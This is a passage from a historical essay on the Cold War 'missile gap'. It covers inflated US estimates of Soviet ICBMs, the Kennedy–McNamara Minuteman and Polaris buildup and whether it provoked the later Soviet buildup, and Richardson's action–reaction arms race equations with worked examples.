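The smaller missile, the SS-7, also had problems. In October 1960 one exploded at Tyuratam while being prepared for launch, killing or injuring hundreds of people, according to accounts that reached the CIA. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, though Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. Work at the range stopped for three months. The Soviet force did not begin to grow substantially until 1962, but it grew quickly after that. Stoertz lists American analysts' limited experience with large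 U.S. missiles among the reasons for their mistake.

### The Air Force high, the Army low

The agencies disagreed most in August 1960, in an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet ICBMs, Dulles 400 and the Air Force 700. Each service stood to gain from its own figure. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for building its own, while the Army and Navy would get more money if the Soviet threat was small.

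Air Force bias explains less about the missile gap than about the bomber gap. In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 185 launchers for mid-1961, within the range of 140 to 200 that the other agencies had accepted. It disagreed with them about later years. All the agencies were wrong about 1961, including the CIA analysts who had disproved the bomber forecasts. Kaplan argues that these analysts had shown only that the Soviet force was not made up of bombers, and had never doubted that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States.

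The Army and Navy came closest. In August 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 launchers in mid-1961, still more than ten times the true number, and by June 1961 they expected "a few". Their colleagues gave these estimates little credit because low figures obviously suited the two services' budgets. Kaplan adds that Navy intelligence had lost standing by refusing for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. The colleagues were right to distrust estimates that suited a service's budget, but they should have distrusted the Air Force's figures for the same reason.

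### The British estimates

Between 1957 and 1961, British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar and perhaps identical raw material. This is good evidence that the American error came from assumptions as well as poor information. The British did not simply have better judgement, since their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the same period.

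The Americans estimated shorter-range missiles more accurately. The new evidence of 1961 forced them to cut their ICBM figure but supported their existing estimate for medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within range of targets in Europe. So each country was less accurate about the missiles that threatened it most directly. Fear may have played a part, but there were other reasons, including a reluctance on both sides of the Atlantic to give up established views.

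### From secret estimates to the 1960 campaign

Politicians and journalists compared the number of missiles that the Soviet Union might have with the number that the United States planned to have. Stoertz considered this comparison one of the main causes of the crisis. Intelligence officers did not compare the two countries' forces or publish their estimates. By Kaplan's figures, the United States planned in 1957 to have 24 Atlas ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961. A possible 500 Soviet missiles against 65 American ones looked like a lead of nearly eight to one. But the figure of 500 rested on the assumption that Moscow would make every effort, while the 65 came from an existing schedule that Washington could raise. The comparison also left out bombers, in which the United States was far ahead.

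Stuart Symington, the Missouri senator who had led the bomber hearings, also took up the missile gap. His informant in 1958 was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests to be reliable, but the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier saw that either this count or the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 had to be wrong. He decided that the forecast was right and that somebody was hiding tests from Dulles. An investigation found no missing tests and suggested that his sources had been counting shorter-range missiles.

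Symington took the complaint to Eisenhower on 29 August 1958. Eisenhower had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2 flights, so he looked complacent again.

Independent experts had no better information. The strategists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the National Intelligence Estimates after 1958 and saw only Air Force figures. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, argued in a widely read article of January 1959 that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack, not how many missiles each side had. That was a better question than the one politicians were asking, but the answer still depended on the size of the Soviet force. Kaplan reports that RAND analysts tested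 their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought were low figures, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

The official estimates only partly supported talk of imminent disaster. In February 1960 the agencies calculated, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that Moscow would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, at least twice as many as they expected it to have. But by August, Dulles projected that the Soviet Union would have a good chance of damaging most of the bomber bases by late 1961.

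John F. Kennedy won the 1960 Democratic nomination over Johnson and Symington and made the missile gap one of his charges against the administration. When he asked Dulles that July how the country stood in the missile race, Dulles said the Defense Department was the right authority on the question. A fuller answer would not have reassured him much, since the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 was substantially unchanged on election day. Kennedy repeated the alarming side of a real dispute, but he did not contradict anything the agencies knew to be true.

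As late as February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the estimating office, wrote in a draft briefing for Congress that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs the USSR now has". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt the weapon was too important to leave them out.

### What Corona and Penkovsky changed

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. His planned route would have taken him over suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs would have shown the launchers there. That evidence might have corrected the missile estimates a year earlier.

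Corona, a secret American satellite that dropped its film back to earth, replaced the U-2. After repeated failures, a single mission in August 1960 returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered enough ground for analysts to begin ruling out places where missiles might be. A mission in December 1960, a month after the election, was the first to photograph an ICBM site. Over three months in mid-1961, analysts positively identified three bases, all unfinished.

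The photographs also indicated which missile the new bases were for. The launching pads at Yur'ya came in pairs, with roads leading to them, and looked like a new set of pads at the test range that the Soviet Union had evidently designed for the smaller missile. The old SS-6 needed pads served by rail and could not have used the new ones without much new equipment. The smaller missile was still failing about half its early tests, so the bases under construction could add little to the Soviet force before the second half of 1962. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sets out this reasoning and reports that the agencies by then had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be.

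Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, contacted Western intelligence in August 1960 and first met British and American officers the following April. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax, because Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM force that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word was not enough to overturn the estimates, and the June 1961 forecast was still far too high. The documents he copied, including a secret journal of the missile forces, showed analysts how Soviet missile units were organised and prepared for war, and gave them their first full view of Soviet strategic thinking.

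The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers on 21 September 1961. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had campaigned on the missile gap, reported the change in the *Washington Post*. Stoertz noted that even this estimate proved somewhat high. But the forecast made at the same time for mid-1963 was correct, which suggests that the estimators' judgement was sound enough once they had direct evidence.

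### Honest error, inflation and bluff

In December 1957 the agencies were mostly guessing, and outside experts found their guesses reasonable. The CIA consulted about 40 advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. The 1960 estimates are harder to defend because they followed a slow Soviet test programme and a failed search for bases. By then analysts were applying a double standard that Kaufmann treats as a sign of inflation. They counted successful tests as evidence of deployment but gave little weight to the missing bases as evidence against it.

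The Air Force's intelligence chief went further in September 1961. He rejected the new figure and said that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961. One of his four reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a substantial ICBM force. This came close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann also counts as a sign of threat inflation.

Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his missile strength, which does not fit the usual picture of a spiral. From late 1958 he was pressing the West to accept his terms for Germany and Berlin within six months, and a reputation for missile strength cost much less than missiles. Garthoff complained that American estimators ignored Soviet reactions, but Khrushchev also appears to have given little weight to how the Americans might react to him. After Sputnik the United States started or speeded up about a dozen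 strategic weapon programmes at once. When the satellite photographs exposed the bluff, the new American Minuteman ICBM was about a year from entering service.

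## What the United States built and how the Soviet Union responded, 1961–1972

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 after a campaign in which he had blamed his opponents for a missile gap. Ten days later he ordered a speed-up of Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines. By the late 1960s the United States had 656 Polaris missiles and 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and more than 1,500 by 1972, nearly 50 percent more than the United States. A real gap had opened about ten years after the false alarm, and the American response to that alarm may have contributed to it.

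### What Kennedy ordered, and when

*Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013), a biography of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, dates the first Polaris order to 30 January 1961 and a second to 28 March, which raised the planned fleet to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. Kennedy also doubled Minuteman production capacity, and 600 of those missiles were on order by the autumn. The intelligence agencies did not correct their estimate of the Soviet force until 21 September.

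The inflated estimates could therefore have driven the first orders, although officials already had doubts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the gap began to fade officially in February 1961, soon after Kennedy took office. Fred Kaplan, on the panel transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said that leading officials understood by about March that there was no gap, except perhaps in America's favour. The intelligence agencies seem to have taken longer, since in June they still credited the Soviet Union with more ICBMs than the 42 or so that the United States had. In March, Kennedy's advisers could therefore suspect that the gap was false without being able to prove it.

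The Kennedy administration had much better evidence when it planned the rest of the force. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* reached the White House in late September. In it, McNamara put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, still above the intelligence agencies' new September estimate, and asked for another 100 Minutemen in underground silos, 50 mobile Minutemen and six more Polaris submarines. He expected to have 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines by 1967. The United States eventually deployed about 400 Minutemen and 192 Polaris missiles beyond what Kennedy had approved before that estimate, so a little over a third of the new force was added after the agencies had found their mistake.

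The table sets McNamara's September 1961 schedule beside the Soviet force as it turned out.

| Mid-year | American ICBMs (planned) | Polaris missiles (planned) | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 42 | 80 | 4 |
| 1962 | 126 | 96 | 38 |
| 1963 | 363 | 144 | 91 |
| 1964 | 849 | 288 | about 200 |

The schedule then rose to 1,231 ICBMs in 1967, but the Pentagon retired its older missiles early and stopped at 1,054. Published counts of Soviet ICBMs differ somewhat, but the force had about 300 in 1966 and about 850 in 1968, matched the American force in size in 1969, and reached about 1,300 in 1970 and just over 1,500 in 1972. American forecasters underestimated this growth.

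### How the number came to be 1,000

The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos by 1967 and another 300 on mobile launchers. McNamara compared what his force and the larger one proposed by the services could destroy after a Soviet surprise attack, using optimistic, middling and pessimistic assumptions. Under each set of assumptions, both forces would destroy the same share of the industry in Soviet cities in 1967, ranging from 68 to 84 per cent depending on the assumptions. The larger force would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. Its extra missiles would help mainly against military targets, and under the middling assumptions they would raise the share of hardened Soviet missile sites destroyed only from 7 to 25 per cent.

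McNamara had resisted the Air Force, but his list of Soviet targets still came from studies made in June 1961, before the estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell sharply. The list allowed for between 400 and 1,100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1965, when the true number was under 300. It also assumed that many of them would be in hardened sites, though McNamara wrote that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles.

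*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported the views of a group of Kennedy's advisers that included Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Most of them thought the proposed force was larger than military needs could justify, particularly in light of the new intelligence. They asked whether 29 submarines threatening about 150 Soviet cities might do as well as 41 threatening 200. They also expected trouble with the public, because the administration would have to argue for the first time that missile programmes should slow down.

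Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many missiles. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, who spoke on the same panel as Kaplan, the answer was that the Soviet Union might start a major programme tomorrow and be ahead in four years. McNamara's own memorandum weakens this argument. He was confident that the United States would discover a larger Soviet programme in time to respond, and he was raising Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 a month. At that rate, the 400 Minutemen that took the force from 600 to 1,000 could be built in less than seven months. Even with the 26 months he thought it took to bring a new missile into service, keeping a factory ready would have given much of the same protection against a Soviet buildup.

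By late 1963 McNamara was justifying the force in a different way. He now asked whether the United States could absorb a Soviet attack and still kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used McNamara's figures against him. Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, pointed out that on expected assumptions the bombers, submarines and other missiles could do this without a single Minuteman. The pessimistic assumptions gave these results for 1969:

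| Minutemen | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 30% |
| 950 | 66 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 68 million | 51% |
| 1,200 | 73 million | 53% |

The target was 68 million deaths, and 1,000 is the first figure in the table that meets it. But this probably doesn't explain the size of the force. Two years earlier, McNamara was already planning to have 1,000 Minutemen by 1967 and defending the number on other grounds. In late 1963 he was asking for 1,200, more than this test required.

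In a comment on the same budget, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an official noted that the numbers changed little when the arguments did. The official suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest force the armed services would accept. Other officials saw that the case was weak but did not contest it. Smith wrote in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* that the White House aide Carl Kaysen seemed to believe 950 Minutemen could do almost the same job as 1,200, but did not press for a cut. One objection Gordon listed to his own proposal was that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget with no further buildup in strategic forces.

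The goal fell from 1,300 to 1,200 in 1963 and then to 1,000. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler objected to the second cut because he wanted to keep a substantial lead over the Soviet Union. The Chiefs prepared to raise the issue again with President Johnson in December 1964, according to Clifton's *Memorandum for the Record*, but the goal stayed at 1,000.

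In *Politics and Force Levels*, the political scientist Desmond Ball devotes separate chapters to intelligence, strategy, the alternative weapons and the pressures on Kennedy. The budget papers support the need to consider all four. Strategic analysis explains why the United States did not build 2,600 Minutemen, but not why it built 1,000. The most likely reason is that McNamara could not get the Air Force and Congress to accept fewer.

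### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told a group of businessmen in Virginia that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver in a first strike. The administration wanted Khrushchev to know that his bluff had failed. Naftali finds it odd that nobody suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the president and his brother Robert had a back channel to him.

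Khrushchev may already have known how well the bluff had been working. The historian John Prados, another member of the panel, said Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Gilpatric's speech showed Khrushchev that the bluff was over. Naftali cites records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council, in which Khrushchev said that war was now possible and that the Americans would play the game the Soviet Union had been playing, by which he meant using military strength to frighten the other side into concessions.

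In Naftali's account, Khrushchev decided that if imaginary missiles no longer frightened the Americans, he would put pressure on them all over the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. His view is plausible because the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles could reach American cities only from somewhere like Cuba, and moving some there was a quick way to make up for the ICBMs it lacked.

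The Presidium records show that American confidence worried Khrushchev, but the passages Naftali quotes do not show that the speech caused him to send missiles to Cuba. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which CIA-backed Cuban exiles had tried to overthrow in April 1961. The speech probably made the decision more attractive without being its only cause.

Even if Naftali is right, Cuba was not a response to the Minuteman programme. In mid-1961 the United States had about 1,700 bombers and 122 long-range missiles, including Polaris but no Minutemen. The superiority that Gilpatric announced consisted mostly of aircraft that the Air Force had bought in the 1950s, some of them sooner than planned because of the bomber gap. The missile gap contributed Khrushchev's bluff and the decision to expose it in public.

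### Evidence that Moscow was answering Washington

According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, which relies here on the historian Steven Zaloga, the Soviet leadership concluded in the early 1960s that about 200 ICBMs would be a workable deterrent, partly because the Soviet economy was weak. The Soviet Union had that many by about 1964 but went on to build 1,500, so its leaders had presumably changed their minds. The United States deployed hundreds of Minutemen in those same years.

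Fear is one possible reason for the Soviet buildup. Naftali says Russian records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. The American buildup could easily have looked to them like preparation for an attack, and the officials who planned it knew this. McNamara rejected a force capable of disarming the Soviet Union partly because Soviet leaders would probably find it intolerable and it might provoke an arms race. The advisers Taylor wrote for asked whether even the proposed force would cause the Soviets to make a major increase in their missiles, "which they otherwise might not do", but admitted that the question was difficult to analyse with any confidence.

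Gorton dates an apparent Soviet decision to seek parity with the United States to the Communist Party's congress of 1966. The date fits the surge in launchers that followed. If parity was the aim, the size of the American force set the target. Had the United States built only 500 Minutemen, parity would have required a smaller Soviet force.

### Evidence that Moscow would have built anyway

The Soviet commitment to missiles began before Kennedy took office. Naftali dates it to late 1959, when Khrushchev returned from the United States convinced that he was spending too much on the military and too little on consumers. He decided to cut conventional forces and invest instead in strategic missiles that would take years to develop. Soviet leaders were short of money for basic things at the time, and records show them discussing whether to add a floor to apartment buildings whose balconies were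 collapsing.

Military organisation also held the programme back at first. The Ground Forces controlled Soviet missiles until about 1960 and had little interest in hitting targets across an ocean, while air defence received more money than strategic attack. The government then created a separate service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, which was powerful and had strong reason to ask for more ICBMs.

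Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, collect much of the case against the view that the United States caused the Soviet buildup. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that defends American nuclear modernisation, and many of their witnesses are former American officials with little first-hand knowledge of decisions in Moscow. Their best evidence is a 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines and colleagues, which drew on interviews with Soviet planners after the Cold War. It concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its defence industry, which had to keep its factories in steady production.

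One of those interviewed, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, which he called "a natural process caused by political factors in the world". The Strategy Bridge takes this as evidence that American restraint would not have changed the Soviet ambition. But American superiority was one of those political factors, and Danilevich's words are also consistent with a wish never to be so far behind again.

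Soviet deployment also sped up as the American force levelled off. Harold Brown, a later Defense Secretary, summed up Soviet behaviour as "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The timing is weaker evidence than it looks that the Soviet Union wasn't reacting to American building, because missile forces take years to build. If Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1960s to match 1,000 Minutemen, they would have been deploying the missiles at about the time the Americans stopped. But if they only wanted to match the Americans, they should have stopped at about 1,000 too, and they went on to 1,500. Perhaps they were compensating for the large American lead in bombers, but industrial momentum and a desire for superiority would also explain the excess.

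In a history of the arms competition completed for the Pentagon in 1981, Ernest May, John Steinbruner and colleagues found that the two countries influenced each other in complex ways, but that neither built its strategic forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other. This finding is consistent with either a large or a small American effect on the Soviet force.

### Whether the missile gap fulfilled itself

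The missile gap estimate was too high, but it was only partly responsible for the American buildup. It gave Kennedy a political reason to speed up Polaris and Minuteman, and McNamara's target list still reflected it, but the planned force did not shrink when the estimate collapsed. Spending did slow, and McNamara expected the annual budget for strategic attack to fall from $9.3 billion in 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967. Naftali says the new intelligence also turned officials' attention towards Soviet subversion in poorer countries and helped bring about a special government group on counterinsurgency in early 1962. The intelligence had less effect on missile numbers because the Air Force, Congress and much of the public wanted them high whatever the Soviet Union had.

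The American buildup was larger than an accurate estimate called for. Kennedy's advisers and Gordon both concluded this at the time from McNamara's own calculations. Insuring against a Soviet buildup does not justify all 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet buildup of the late 1960s vindicates McNamara only if the Soviet Union would have built those missiles without American ones to match.

The Soviet Union probably responded to the American buildup by seeking parity, and perhaps by sending missiles to Cuba. The evidence is weakest on the fifth question, whether it would have done the same anyway. The Soviet Union had chosen missiles over bombers in the 1950s and had a new service and a large industry devoted to them, so it would almost certainly have built several hundred ICBMs by the early 1970s. It is much less certain that it would have built 1,500. A Soviet document from the mid-1960s that derived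 the planned number of launchers from the number of Minutemen would largely settle the question. Without one, the case for an American cause rests largely on timing and on the general Soviet wish for parity.

Even such a document would not show that the missile gap was fully self-fulfilling. The false estimate accounts for only some of the American missiles, so it can explain only part of the Soviet response to them. At most, the evidence supports the view that a mistaken fear led the United States to build a somewhat larger force somewhat sooner, and that this probably made the Soviet force larger than it would otherwise have been.

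## The action–reaction model of arms races

The dispute over whether American missiles led the Soviet Union to build a larger force is part of a wider argument about how arms races work. In the action–reaction model, each side arms mainly in response to what the other has done or may do next. If the model is right, an exaggerated estimate of the threat leads one state to build too much, and its rival then builds more to keep up.

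### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, put the idea into two equations, in which *x* stands for the arms of Country X and *y* for the arms of Country Y. His main book on the subject, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out in 1960, seven years after his death.

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast that country is adding to its arms. In the equation for X, the term *ky* represents fear. The more arms Y has, the faster X builds, and *k* measures how strongly X reacts. The term *ax* represents cost and weariness, which slow X down as its own forces grow. The last term, *g*, covers everything that would make X arm even if Y had nothing, such as an old grievance, an ambition or an arms industry in need of orders. It can be negative if X is friendly towards Y. In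 the equation for Y, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

The last two of the five questions are about *l* and *h*. If *l* is zero, Y does not react to X's arms. If *h* is large, Y would have armed heavily anyway.

If Y adds one weapon, X wants *k/a* more, and Y then wants *kl/ab* more in response. If *kl/ab* is less than one, each round of building is smaller than the last and both forces level off. This stability condition, *ab* > *kl*, means that cost outweighs fear. Otherwise, if both countries have some grievance, the forces grow without limit.

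For example, if *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 10, building stops when 2*x* = *y* + 10 and 2*y* = *x* + 10, so both sides settle at 10. The condition holds, since 4 is greater than 1, and each round of building is a quarter the size of the one before.

Richardson described his equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. He did not believe governments were bound to act this way.

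### What an overestimate does

Now suppose X believes that Y has 50 percent more arms than it does. X reacts to 1.5*y* instead of *y*, while Y still sees X correctly. X settles at 14 and Y at 12. X's mistake has led Y to build more arms, though still fewer than the 15 that X feared at the start. X is not reassured, because it still overestimates Y's arms by half and now thinks Y has 18.

The table gives the result for larger errors.

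| X's estimate of Y, as a multiple of the truth | What X first feared | Where X settles | Where Y settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 3.5 | 35 | 110 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | never | never |

With these coefficients, if X's estimate is three times Y's true strength, Y eventually becomes exactly as strong as X feared. If the estimate is higher than that, Y ends up even stronger than X first estimated. At four times Y's true strength, each round of building is as large as the one before, and no stable level exists.

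The missile estimates for 1961 were 35 to 50 times too high, but no runaway arms race followed. One reason is that the error did not grow in step with the Soviet force. If X overestimates Y's force by a fixed number of weapons, the effect is the same as an increase in *g*, and the forces always settle. In the example, an overestimate of five weapons would lead X to settle at about 13.3 and Y at about 11.7. The American error was closer to this kind, since analysts imagined a large force when the real one hardly existed, and corrected their estimates before the real one grew.

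The equations do not fit the period after the correction well. Both sides should drift back to 10 once X sees Y accurately again, but the American missile force kept growing.

### McNamara's San Francisco speech

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave the model its best-known form on 18 September 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco. Three months earlier, he had tried the argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, he explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021).

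McNamara said in San Francisco that "actions—or even realistically possible actions" by one side to build up nuclear forces necessarily trigger reactions by the other, whatever either side intends. The words "realistically possible" distinguish his version from Richardson's, in which a country responds to arms its rival already has. McNamara's planners respond to arms the rival might have years later, because they are uncertain what it will build and their own weapons take years to arrive.

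The remaining step is planning for the worst. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" about an enemy's capabilities and intentions. He doubted that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, but he called the question in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate whatever Moscow intended.

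His example was the missile gap. In 1961, he told the editors, the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but had the industry to build many more, and Washington could not be sure that the Soviets would choose not to. The United States therefore built a large force of Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance against a Soviet buildup that was only theoretically possible. With better information, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He insisted that the decision had been justified at the time, but said that the Soviet buildup of the later 1960s was partly a reaction to it, because Soviet planners must have feared that the Americans were building toward a first-strike force.

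Here McNamara, who ran the American side of the race, comes close to admitting that it was self-fulfilling. His account is better evidence about the American side than the Soviet side, because he was inferring what Soviet planners thought. He had argued the same way from the weapons themselves in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The Soviet Union was putting a new, fairly small missile, the SS-11, into hardened and scattered silos, which he took as a sign that it wanted to protect its missiles from an American first strike. The inference is reasonable, since such silos matter most to a country that expects to be hit first, but it better explains why the Soviet Union protected its missiles than why it built so many.

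McNamara's account flattered him even on the American side of the arms race. Uncertainty can explain the orders of early 1961 but hardly the 400 Minutemen he added after the estimate of Soviet missiles fell. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he had not understood at first that the Air Force and the CIA held different estimates. A critic in The New York Review of Books rejected the argument that the missiles were insurance and called the decision McNamara's "surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap", a victory of politics over reason that wasted billions.

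McNamara was defending worst-case planning, which by his own account drove the arms race. If X and Y in Richardson's equations each plan against a rival 50 percent larger than the real one, each settles at 20. That is twice the level accurate planners would have reached, and more than the 15 that either feared at first. With these coefficients, any exaggeration the two sides share, however small, leads each to build more than the other first feared. If each estimates the other at twice its real size, the forces never level off. Worst-case planning looks prudent to each government separately because it ignores how the other will respond.

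McNamara's solution was to avoid weapons that the other side would feel obliged to counter. The Soviet Union was already deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, designed to destroy incoming warheads. University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* quotes him arguing against a heavy American system because the Soviets would be "strongly motivated" to enlarge their offensive force enough to offset it. Inside the administration, he had estimated that the resulting contest would cost each side $30–40 billion over two decades and leave neither better off. He then announced a lighter defence against China. By this time the United States was also developing MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads each aimed at a separate target, partly to counter the Soviet defences.

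### Slow rivals and rivals with their own plans

James Schlesinger, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later became Secretary of Defense, called the action–reaction model "half-baked". According to The Strategy Bridge, he objected that the model left out bureaucracy and money. A government that has noticed a threat still has to persuade its armed services and find the budget, so responses come late and in odd forms, and some weaknesses persist for years. The Soviet Ground Forces' neglect of the ICBM fits his account. His objection weakens McNamara's picture of prompt and accurate countermoves more than it weakens the idea that American missiles eventually led to Soviet ones.

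The strategist Colin Gray objected that arms races express political conflict. In Richardson's terms, he was arguing that *g* and *h* matter more than *k* and *l*. Trachtenberg and colleagues follow him and add two patterns that Richardson's basic equations leave out. The first is that one state's restraint may tempt the other to build. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, told them that McNamara's freeze of Minuteman at 1,000 missiles gave Soviet planners a fixed target to design against. The second is that a buildup may discourage a rival, which in the equations means a negative *l*. If *l* is −1 in the worked example, the forces settle at 6 and 2. When X then exaggerates Y's arms by half, X rises to about 6.4 and Y falls to about 1.8, so the false alarm weakens the rival. This is the deterrence model that Jervis contrasted with the spiral model.

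McNamara's word "necessarily" is too strong, because the Soviet Union did not build a bomber fleet to match the B-52s. This one case does not show how often *l* is positive or how large it is; both have to be estimated from data.

### Fitting the equations to real rivalries

Richardson tried this on the four powers whose rivalry preceded the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. For simplicity, he gave both sides the same *k* and the same *a*. Adding the two equations then shows that total spending grows each year by (*k* − *a*) times its size, plus a constant, so a graph of yearly growth against total spending should be a straight line.

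| Years | Spending of the four powers at start and end (£ million) | Increase (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 199.2 to 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 204.8 to 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 214.9 to 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 238.7 to 289.0 | 50.3 |

The four points lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73. The positive slope means that *k* was larger than *a*, so the race was unstable, and war broke out in 1914.

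The fit rests on only four points, and many kinds of accelerating growth would give a nearly straight line. Russia was rebuilding after its defeat by Japan in 1905, which would have raised total spending whatever Germany did. Richardson tested only the sum of the budgets, so his result does not show that either side was reacting to the other.

Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, tested Cold War data for a pattern that Richardson's equations would produce, without fitting the equations themselves. He counted a period as a race in quantity if one side's arms grew by an average of at least 5 per cent a year for three years or more and the other side's grew to match within about a year, allowing extra time for developing weapons. He also looked for rising fear. Using American and Soviet spending, manpower and nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1973, he found an intense race in 1949–53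 and a moderate one in 1961–68.

Over the whole period from 1947, American military spending grew by an average of about 6 per cent a year. Soviet spending grew by 5 per cent a year on Moscow's announced figures, or 7 per cent on Jennings's own estimate. Jennings concluded that the period barely qualified as a race. Even that conclusion depends on how growth is averaged, because both budgets roughly tripled in about 25 years, which is a compound rate of only 4.5 per cent a year. Relative to national income, military spending did not look like a race at all, apart from a few years.

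Leaving out war costs, American military spending stayed roughly flat after 1953, while Soviet spending climbed steadily and did not follow the American cuts after 1968. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute found in 1965 that changes in the two countries' military budgets were only vaguely related. This evidence counts against a quick, strong reaction, but it does not rule out a slow one, or a reaction in missiles that total budgets would not show.

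Total defence budgets are a poor measure of what a rival fears. Jennings had to decide how much of the cost of the Korean and Vietnam wars to count as part of the contest with Moscow, and chose half. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that a volunteer army costs far more per soldier than a conscript one, and that a new weapon may only replace an old one at the end of its life. They cite a 38 per cent real fall in American defence spending between 1968 and 1978, while Soviet nuclear forces expanded. But 1968 was near the height of the Vietnam War, and much of the fall therefore had nothing to do with restraint towards the Soviet Union.

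Counting missiles avoids some of these problems, but it cannot separate a country's reaction to its rival from its own ambitions when the rival's force stays constant. From 1967 the American ICBM force stayed at 1,054. The Soviet force grew by about 275 missiles a year between 1966 and 1968, by about 225 a year over the next two years and by about 100 a year after that. Richardson's equation for Y produces this kind of slowdown as a country nears its settled level. But because the American force, *x*, did not change, *lx* + *h* is a constant, so the Soviet figures fit equally well if Moscow was reacting to the American force, with a large *l*, or if it had wanted about 1,500 missiles all along, with *l* at zero and a large *h*.

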